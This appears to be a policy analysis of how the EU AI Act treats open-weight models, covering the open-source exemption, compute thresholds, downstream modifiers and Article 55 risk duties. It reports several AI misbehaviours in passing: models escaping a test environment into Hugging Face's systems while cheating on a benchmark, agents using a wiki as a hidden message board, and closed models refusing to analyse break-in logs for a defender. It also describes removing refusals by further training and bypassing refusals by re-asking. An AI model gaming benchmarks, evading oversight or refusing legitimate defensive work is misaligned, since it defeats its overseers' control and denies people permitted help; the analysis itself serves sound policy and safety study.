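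Huxiu says Virkkunen confirmed the requests on 29 August, but Euractiv had published her interview on 26 August. Huxiu also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies as recipients without separating the two groups. Virkkunen's own account is more reliable, and it does not mean that the Commission questioned more than 30 companies about systemic risk.

It is unclear how many open-weight developers received a request. Virkkunen named no companies, and Huxiu reports that the Commission has not published a full list. OpenAI, which publishes gpt-oss, received one, but Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links it to the agent incidents rather than to the open models. In December, the AI Accountability Lab still could not find a training summary for gpt-oss or several IBM Granite models, so their developers fit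 Virkkunen's description of the companies asked about copyright, though they may not have been among them.

No Chinese recipient has been confirmed either. Huxiu writes that the recipients came from different regions, which is weak evidence that they included Chinese developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence that open developers lack. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A developer that has published a model's weights for commercial purposes can hardly argue that the model has not reached the market.

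### Staff and tests of Chinese models

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reports that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, including OpenAI and DeepSeek. Some people may be included in both figures, and neither figure is the Office's total staff. A panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, also support the Office.

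The AI Office's team is too small to examine every release closely. It will probably look first at systemic-risk models, public complaints and missing training summaries, which are easy to spot. A small developer that wrongly claims the exemption may therefore go unnoticed for years, unless a company that depends on its model complains.

The EU is also testing what Chinese open-weight models can and cannot do (Chang, 2026, *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*). Chang presents the tests as part of the EU's response to cybersecurity risks from AI, not as formal evaluations under Article 92. The results could still matter for the exemption. If a model proved as capable as the most advanced ones, the Commission would have grounds to examine whether it carries systemic risk, and its provider would lose the exemption if it did. The tests cannot show whether a licence qualifies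 or whether the developer respected copyright.

### Reaching a provider without a representative

The Act applies to providers outside the EU, but an exempt provider does not need a representative there, so the AI Office has to write to the developer directly. The training summary helps because its template has a field for the provider's contact details, but the developers that are hardest to reach may also be the ones that have not published a summary. The website that hosts the weights could forward a letter, but it is not the provider and does not have to answer for the model.

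Whether the developer responds depends largely on what it could lose. DeepSeek sells access to its models, and a company that wants European customers has reason to cooperate with a regulator that can close the market to it. A laboratory with no staff, assets or sales in the EU has much less reason. The Commission could still fine it but would struggle to collect the money abroad, because courts often refuse to enforce another jurisdiction's public penalties.

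A representative would not fully solve this problem, because the Commission would still have to collect any fine from the provider. With the exemption, the AI Office mainly loses a reliable address and someone who has checked the provider's compliance. An exempt developer could partly make up for this by publishing an email address for regulators next to the weights.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

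Open licences let other companies train a model further and release the result. Such a company, which the Commission calls a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in the Guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

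Training the earlier example, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. Using the same formula, a modifier would reach this line after training all the parameters on 5 trillion more tokens:

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That would cost about $270,000 at the rental price and chip speed assumed earlier. Most modifications are far smaller. A hospital that trains the model on 100 million tokens of its own records uses 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, a fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test.

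The threshold is relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed limit would therefore cover modest changes to large models but miss substantial changes to small ones. Compute is still an imperfect measure of change. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes very little compute, but it may matter more than training it on trillions of tokens of extra text. Removing refusals this way could count as a "significant change" under the general test, but it would not meet the compute threshold.

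The Guidelines also do not address successive modifications by different companies. If one company used 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train the example model further and a second company then used the same amount, neither would exceed the threshold. Together they would have trained the model on more than eight trillion additional tokens, and neither would have to publish a summary of that data.

### Estimating the original compute

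A modifier needs to know how much compute the original developer used, but an exempt developer does not have to document it. If the modifier can neither find nor estimate the figure, it must use a threshold of a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, for a model without systemic risk. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it would reach the threshold after training on about 700 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

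The training summary can provide a better estimate. If the original developer ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens", training must have taken at least 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A third of that is 1.6 × 10^23, so a modifier that uses less compute than this is safely below the threshold. The original developer can spare others this calculation by publishing its compute figure, which takes almost no effort.

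### Open and closed versions

A modifier does not inherit the original developer's exemption. If it becomes a provider, its own release has to meet the conditions. The table shows the outcome for a company that modifies the example model and puts its version on the EU market.

| What the company does | Compute | Its duties as a model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on 4 trillion tokens and releases the result, openly or not | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Normally none |
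| Trains on 6 trillion tokens and publishes the result under Apache 2.0, with the required information | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Copyright policy and training summary for the new data; cooperation with the authorities |
| Trains on 6 trillion tokens, keeps the weights private and sells access | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | The same, plus documentation of the changes for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model; a representative if it is based outside the EU |

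The modifier's duties cover only what it changed. It does not have to describe the original 15 trillion training tokens or check whether the first developer respected copyright opt-outs. Recital 109 suggests that the modifier add information about its changes to the "already existing technical documentation".

That suggestion works poorly when the original model is exempt, because there may be no documentation to add to. In the closed case, the company would document its 6 trillion tokens, but nobody would have to document how the first developer designed and tested the original model. Customers would get documentation covering less than a third of the training data. They could still read what the first developer published if they knew which model the company had started from.

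The original licence also limits how a modifier can release its version. If the original model is under the MIT licence, the modifier can choose between an open and a closed release. A share-alike licence may require an open release. If the original licence bars large companies or commercial use, the modifier cannot grant rights that it never received, so its version cannot qualify for the exemption even if the modifier adds no restrictions.

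A modifier that exceeds the compute threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model cannot claim the exemption. The Commission presumes that the new model also carries systemic risk, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the obligations for systemic-risk models. If the original model's training compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The rules are less clear about modifications that take an open model past 10^25 FLOP. Training the larger Apertus 1.5 model took roughly 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so another 3 × 10^24 would push the total just over the threshold. The Act counts "cumulative" compute, which suggests adding the two figures. The modifier would then have the duties of a provider of a model with systemic risk, while the original Apertus model could remain exempt.

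## Why open models with systemic risk get no exemption

Open models with systemic risk get no exemption under Articles 53(2) and 54(6), even if the developer meets every condition on licence, publication and payment. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". In recital 104 of the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the legislators considered that an open licence and published weights are not "a sufficient reason" to excuse the provider of such a model.

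### How an open model crosses the line

Most models classified as having systemic risk will be classified that way because their training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Providers reserve chips long before they train a large model, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, possibly months before the model is ready for release. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

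A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting training compute after release, because the Commission treats all later training by the same provider as part of the same model. Suppose a laboratory trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and publishes it under the MIT licence, so that it qualifies for the exemption. A year later, the laboratory decides to train it on another 2 trillion tokens, which adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25. The laboratory must now notify the Commission. Since both releases count as one model, the exemption probably ends for the first one too, even though people downloaded it when it was below the threshold.

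The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. That test suits a paid API with customer accounts but works poorly for published weights, because a company that downloads them does not usually register with the developer. After six months, the provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

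Compute is only evidence of capability, so a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be among the most advanced. As Article 51(1)(a) is worded, such a model carries systemic risk. But its provider has no duty to notify the Commission, because at present only compute triggers notification. The Commission would have to notice the model and designate it. The Guidelines do not explain whether a provider that knows its model is among the most advanced may wait for that to happen.

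### The compute of well-known open models

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, or "experts", and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, for example, has 896 experts and uses 16 per token. For these models, P in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D is the number of parameters that process each token, not the total.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
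|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |

Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, exceeds the compute threshold almost fourfold. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), K2 has a trillion total parameters, more than twice as many as the Llama model, but took less than a tenth of the compute to train.

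A threshold based on compute can miss highly capable models. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, built on DeepSeek-V3, in January 2025. R1 came close to the leading models of the time on popular benchmarks, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), although the main training run used only a third of 10^25 FLOP. A provider in that position could claim the exemption unless the Commission designated its model or the provider concluded that it was among the most advanced.

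The open-weight models of 2026 are much closer to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an analysis published on Substack, puts the parameters used per token at 49 billion for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 104.2 billion for Kimi K3. By the same formula, V4-Pro would reach the threshold after about 34 trillion training tokens, and K3 after about 16 trillion.

If Moonshot had trained K3 on only as much text as K2, the main run would have used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. But the Commission counts cumulative compute, and Moonshot did a great deal of training after the main run. It trained nine "teacher" models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It then combined their abilities in K3. Developers also tend to train larger models on more data. K3 is therefore probably above the threshold, though only Moonshot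 can calculate the exact figure.

K3 would have been a candidate for designation anyway. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that, on release, K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA v2 and second only to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work.

Better training methods also weaken the link between compute and capability. Moonshot reported that K3's design and training used compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's. With a gain of that size, a developer could use 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well within the exempt range, to get a result that used to take 10^25. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with such advances.

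### Contesting the classification

When a provider notifies the European Commission, it can argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. It has to show, with benchmark results or forecasts, that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission will accept only arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision and hear the provider's views.

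The provider must comply with all the duties while it waits for the Commission's decision. If the Commission accepts its arguments, the systemic-risk duties end when the provider is told, and an open model that meets the other conditions can use the exemption again. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The provider of an older model may have a good case against classification, because the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the most capable models of 2024 but is far behind those of 2026. A provider that notified a comparable model today could cite that gap, although the Commission would also consider how far the compute exceeded the threshold. But a provider that notified its model while it was at the frontier has no obvious way to end the classification after other models overtake it, because the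 Guidelines provide for later reassessment only of designated models.

Moonshot AI would struggle to make this argument for K3, because its model card describes K3 as "designed for frontier intelligence" and as the company's most capable model to date.

Under paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, a provider cannot rebut the classification by showing that it has reduced a model's risks or plans to do so, for example by training the model to refuse requests about weapons. Such measures count only towards the provider's duty to reduce risks. The rule is easy to justify for open weights, because users can often undo refusal training. But the Commission also applies it to closed models, whose providers can also block dangerous requests on their own servers.

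Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is harder to classify. The developer could present this as evidence about the model's capabilities, since the Commission asks providers how they selected their data. The argument would succeed only if the model as a whole were less capable than the most advanced models. A model that leads in programming would still count as one of them even if it knew nothing about viruses.

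### What changes when a model crosses

The provider of an open model with systemic risk gets none of the open-source exemptions and must also meet the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. Its technical documentation must be more detailed than for a model without systemic risk, and must describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

When an open model is classified as having systemic risk, its provider loses the exemption and, separately, takes on the risk duties in Article 55. The exemption has never covered those duties, so a provider like Moonshot would still have to meet all of them even if legislators extended the exemption to every open model.

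Losing the exemption makes no difference to some providers. K3's licence already rules it out, so the classification would add only the risk duties. A company that publishes a model under the MIT licence, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro, would also lose the exemption, but the paperwork is a small expense for a developer at this level. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip hours and costs about $11 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether openness should reduce the risk duties, or at least count in the provider's favour.

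### The reasoning behind recital 104

The recital states a conclusion and leaves most of the reasoning unstated. The argument seems to run as follows:

1. The legislators lifted some duties for open models because publishing a model makes it transparent.
2. Transparency does not prevent misuse or accidents.
3. The most capable models can cause harm that spreads widely.
4. Openness alone therefore cannot excuse the provider of such a model from its duties.

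Transparency is only half of the legislators' case for the exemption. The other half, the economic benefit of open models, applies at least as strongly to the most capable ones. A European start-up gains more from a free model near the frontier than from one with 8 billion parameters. Recital 104 does not address this point. Denying the exemption to models with systemic risk is justified only if their extra risk outweighs the economic benefit of sparing their providers some work.

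The documentation duties return when an open model passes 10^25 FLOP, although passing that threshold does not make the model less transparent. There is a good reason to require the technical file, because the authorities need to know how the provider tested for dangerous capabilities, and nobody can read this from the weights. A representative is also more useful when the AI Office may have to reach the provider quickly about a serious incident. The case for restoring the information pack for other companies is weaker, because a company that builds a product needs much the same information whether the model it uses is just below the threshold or just above it.

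Transparency can do something to prevent misuse and accidents. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to US policymakers signed by 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, argues that openness may be one of the most important routes to AI safety. It reasons that more outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, just as many programmers find flaws in open-source software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, agrees that some safety research requires access to the weights.

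The comparison with software is less convincing when it comes to repairs. If someone finds a flaw in a web server, the developer publishes a fix, and the server's owner installs it because the flaw puts the owner at risk. But correcting a model that helps with cyberattacks protects people other than its user, so an attacker has no reason to install the new version, and the old weights remain in circulation.

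Safeguards inside open models have also proved weak. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly when it involved working out how a program functions without its source code. The testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times, without having to alter the weights.

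Keeping a model closed does not prevent all accidents. The letter's signatories point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Such risks are a good reason to regulate closed models, as Article 55 already does, but not a reason to exempt open ones.

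The legislators' argument holds even if transparency sometimes helps, as long as outside scrutiny cannot reliably replace the provider's own tests before release, when only the provider has the weights.

**Harm that spreads widely.** The best recent evidence concerns cyberattacks. AISI gave the two Chinese models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that require an expert. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as a closed model released five months earlier.

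AISI also let the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was behind the frontier at its own release. AISI concluded that leading open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

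The results suggest that dangerous abilities reach open models within months of appearing in closed ones. They also show a problem with the Act's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from before those jumps. Whether it counts as one of the "most advanced" is debatable, but it was as useful to an attacker as the best model of February had been. The compute threshold helps because it does not rise automatically as the most advanced models improve.

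### What attackers use

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attackers who use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September. Attackers were using tools that security experts had built to test their own defences, and reportedly used one of them, Artex, to attack the European Commission in October. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of these tools, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

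Safety advocates can take this as evidence that the misuse of open models is no longer hypothetical. When attackers run a model on their own computers, the developer has no account to close and no logs to check. Lawfare similarly judged in July 2026 that open-weight models had become extremely useful for organising various cyberattacks. It cited an independent evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting new flaws.

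Open-weight developers can cite the same NCSC warning in their favour. The agency mentioned illegally resold API access alongside open models, so closing the weights would not have stopped all the attackers. It also found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Developers can therefore argue that the remedy is better security rather than more duties for them.

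The warning is good evidence that openness lowers the cost of misuse. It is much weaker evidence for denying the exemption only to the most capable models, because the NCSC described the open models as cheap and capable, not as the best available. Attackers may well be using models below 10^25 FLOP, which are therefore exempt. AISI estimated that one 100-million-token run against its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. An attacker who wants to try thousands of targets may prefer the cheaper model even if it fails more often.

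### The developers' case

While legislators were still negotiating, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, argued for lighter rules in *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*. It proposed amendments to the European Parliament's draft, which placed the same duties on all "foundation models", the draft's term for general-purpose models. The company warned that a large corporation with a compliance department might manage these duties, but independent researchers and ordinary developers could not.

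Its amendments would have based the duties on intended use. Even a free model would have had to meet the full requirements if its developer intended it for a high-risk system, while a commercial model released for other purposes would have had to follow only general principles, which asked for "best efforts" on matters like human oversight and technical robustness. A model as capable as K3 could have been subject only to those principles if its developer did not intend it for high-risk uses.

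The final Act addresses much of Stability AI's criticism, because the "everyday developers" the company wanted to protect are mostly outside the top tier. Most small developers never come near 10^25 FLOP. Someone who fine-tunes a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would have to spend about $3.7 million, at the same rental price, to reach the one-third threshold for becoming a provider. The company's objection to regulating models by capability instead of use remains. Safety advocates would reply that a developer's intentions matter little after publication, because users decide what a general-purpose model is for.

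Competition is a stronger argument at the frontier. The Nvidia letter warned that relying on a few closed models would concentrate critical technology among a few providers and create single points of failure. Open weights let other companies host the same model, which pushes prices down and lets customers switch hosts without losing the model they have adapted. But the Act does not forbid publishing a frontier model. Duties that apply equally to open and closed models harm competition only if open developers find them harder to meet, for instance because they earn less from each user.

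Stability AI argued that open models let European organisations build their own AI without handing over their data or depending on a handful of foreign companies. But organisations that use a foreign laboratory's open model still depend on that laboratory for the next version. If the systemic-risk duties led it to withhold that version from the EU, as Meta withheld its multimodal Llama 4 models, European companies would lose access while their competitors elsewhere kept it.

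The signatories of the industry letter also have commercial reasons to favour open weights. Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) explains. Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed models but later added their support, so business interests do not explain every signature.

### Attackers and defenders

The two sides disagree most directly over whether attackers or defenders gain more from capable open models. The signatories of the industry letter argued that defenders need models as strong as the attackers' to detect and imitate attacks. Hugging Face's experience that month supported their argument. According to Axios, closed commercial models refused on security grounds to analyse the logs of the break-in by OpenAI's models, so the company used open models on its own computers instead.

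Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign the letter, replied in a statement in late July. It opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But it doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Its main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even in the best case.

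In an assessment of the cyber threat up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected capable open-source models to make it easier to build AI tools for both attack and defence. Martin reports that one of the agency's technology chiefs, David Chismon, has since warned that AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

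Hugging Face's experience shows that open models can be valuable to defenders, especially when closed ones refuse legitimate requests, but not that defenders need them as soon as a new level of capability appears. If only closed models have a capability for the first few months, their providers can give trusted defenders early access and time to fix weaknesses. For this reason, AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as useful preparation time. Releasing a frontier model with open weights removes that time, though defenders without early access to the closed models would get little benefit from it anyway.

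Biological risk is a harder case for open-weight developers, because nobody can protect a population as fast as a company can update its software. But this risk is less well documented than the cyberattacks. AISI tested only cyber capabilities and warned against drawing conclusions about others. Anthropic itself wanted pre-release tests to determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it.

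### The line as drawn

Some critics think the Act is too lenient. In *Taxonomy to Regulation*, Arda (2024) assessed the preliminary agreement on the Act and counted both the open-source exceptions and the high threshold for systemic risk among its loopholes. DeepSeek R1 later gave some support to the criticism of the threshold. Open-weight developers could reply that the Commission can designate a capable model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, and that a much lower threshold would impose expensive duties on the developers of many models that pose little danger.

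Anthropic's position is closer to the law. It called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable ones entirely. The EU applies the same risk duties to open and closed models in the top tier, but it also places some basic duties on providers below that tier. Anthropic sells models that compete with K3, so it has a commercial interest in duties for open rivals, but it would have to meet the same duties itself.

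The Nvidia letter does not directly oppose the EU's line, because its signatories were arguing against American restrictions on open models and did not mention the Act. They accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified versions. They differ from the EU mainly on timing, since they call for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Article 55 requires a provider to look for risks before anyone has been harmed.

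Waiting for evidence of harm can work for a closed model, because the provider can then restrict access. Once a provider has published the weights, it can no longer do this. This is a strong reason to require tests before an open release, even if one expects most of them to find nothing alarming.

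## Applying risk duties to weights that cannot be recalled

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The risk duties are the same for open and closed models, but once a provider releases a model's weights, it can correct or switch off only the copies it runs itself.

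The most detailed guide to the four duties is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and their three example models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were all closed. The experts still included several provisions on open release.

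| Duty | Before publication | For downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model, including versions altered as an attacker might alter them | Test again when new tools or methods make the model more capable |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Filter the training data, build in safeguards, delay or cancel the release | Warn users, offer protective tools, take down the official download |
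| Incident reporting | Set up channels through which outsiders can report problems | Follow news, forums and research, and report incidents that come to light |
| Cybersecurity | Protect the weights against theft | None under the Code |

### Evaluation

People who download a model can remove its safeguards, so an evaluation of an open model has to cover what others could turn it into. Under the Code, testers must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors". Elicitation means using technical methods to bring out everything a model can do, and further training is one of the methods the Code lists. Testers must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for testing most risks, and it normally requires qualified outsiders to run tests too.

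OpenAI did something close to this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could not train such a model from scratch but could train a finished one further. The researchers played this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They first trained it to stop refusing harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks.

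The researchers compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It also scored below o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field.

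OpenAI also considered what the release would add to the open models people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same extra training, so their comparison probably overstates the altered version's lead.

The study suggests that providers can evaluate open weights in the way the Code requires, at least if they have OpenAI's resources. A smaller laboratory might struggle to imitate an attacker with a million-dollar budget. The result also reflects the methods of August 2025. Methods for further training improve after the weights are published, so a later attacker may get more out of the same weights than OpenAI could.

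The duty to evaluate therefore continues after publication. Providers record their assessment in a Model Report for the AI Office and must update it if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. For their most capable models, they must normally update it at least every six months. They can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities have not changed, but an open-weight provider cannot assume this just because the weights are the same. The Code lists access to new tools and more computing power at the time of use among the things that can change a model's capabilities, and outsiders can add both.

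Publishing the weights makes one part of the duty easier to meet. After release, providers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and the European Commission accepts a public download as one way to do this. If the provider has made a private version with fewer safeguards, it must normally give the evaluators access to that too.

### Risk assessment and mitigation

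Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, release and use, so a provider must consider what other people may do with the weights. The risk assessment includes how the provider releases the model, because the Code lists "release and distribution strategies" among the possible sources of systemic risk. The Code also lists a model's "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails".

The provider then has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It sets its own criteria in advance, normally as levels of capability, and must leave a safety margin in case people get around its safeguards or the model proves more capable than the tests showed. The provider of a hosted model can start with a small margin and tighten its safeguards if that proves too small, but the provider of an open model needs a margin that will still be sufficient years later.

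If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must not go ahead until it has reduced it. Its safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how it plans to release the model. The Code gives further training by an attacker as an example of such pressure. This requirement affects the usual safeguards differently:

- Filters on what users type and what the model answers work only on services whose operators choose to run them.
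- Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights themselves, so the safeguard is present in every copy, but people can train it away.
- Removing dangerous material from the training data also affects every copy, and is harder to undo.
- A provider can limit access at first and publish the weights later, or not at all.
- It can publish protective tools, such as a separate model that detects dangerous requests, which will help honest hosts but not stop an attacker.

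The Code also mentions changing the licence as a way to restrict a model, but this would not affect people who already have the model under an irrevocable licence, or deter criminals.

### Safeguards built into the weights

Most research on lasting safeguards has tried to alter a finished model so that others cannot easily change it back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that others can consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred training steps or fewer, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The researchers instead tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place.

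The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, they first searched the data for terms common in papers on dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two such terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. This check took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

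The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. They discarded many of the standard questions because a model could score 46% just by picking the longest of four answers. On the questions hardest to guess, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

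The team then tried to restore the filtered-out knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with conventional safeguards did. They also kept their protection when trained on unrelated encyclopedia text, which quickly wore away the conventional safeguards. A company adapting an open model for harmless purposes could therefore accidentally disable a conventional safeguard, but would be less likely to undo the effect of filtering.

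Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information included with a question. Adding a conventional safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the documents could also read them without the model, so the model may add little.

It is unclear whether the method would work as well on frontier models. By the usual formula, training one of the tested models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the systemic-risk threshold. A far larger model might infer some of the missing facts from its remaining data. The tests also measured factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out an attack.

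OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered the training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction in biology data. After both had been trained to stop refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini. Halving some datasets is a much weaker measure than removing every suspicious document, so the two studies are consistent. They suggest that filtering has to be thorough to have much effect.

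Filtering training data probably works better against biological risks than against cyberattacks. A developer can remove most virology from a coding assistant's training data without making the assistant worse at coding, but finding and exploiting a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as repairing it.

A developer that relies on filtering training data also has to decide to do so before training begins. If tests on the finished model reveal dangerous knowledge, the developer would have to filter the data and train the model again, which costs millions of dollars for a frontier model.

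### Incident reporting

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm such as death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition refers to systems, whereas Article 55 applies to models. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September 2025, expressly excludes reports about systemic-risk models.

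Providers therefore have to rely mainly on the Code, which sets deadlines for a first report:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to people, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law.

The deadline starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. Cybersecurity breaches are on this list but not in the Act's definition, so a provider outside the Code may not have to report every serious one. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

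OpenAI reported that break-in to the AI Office. According to Cornelißen, it also filed a report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. In both cases the company was running the models itself and could examine their actions. Even so, it was unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident promptly. Its leadership had reportedly known for weeks before the company confirmed the incident publicly, and the Commission would not say when it received the report.

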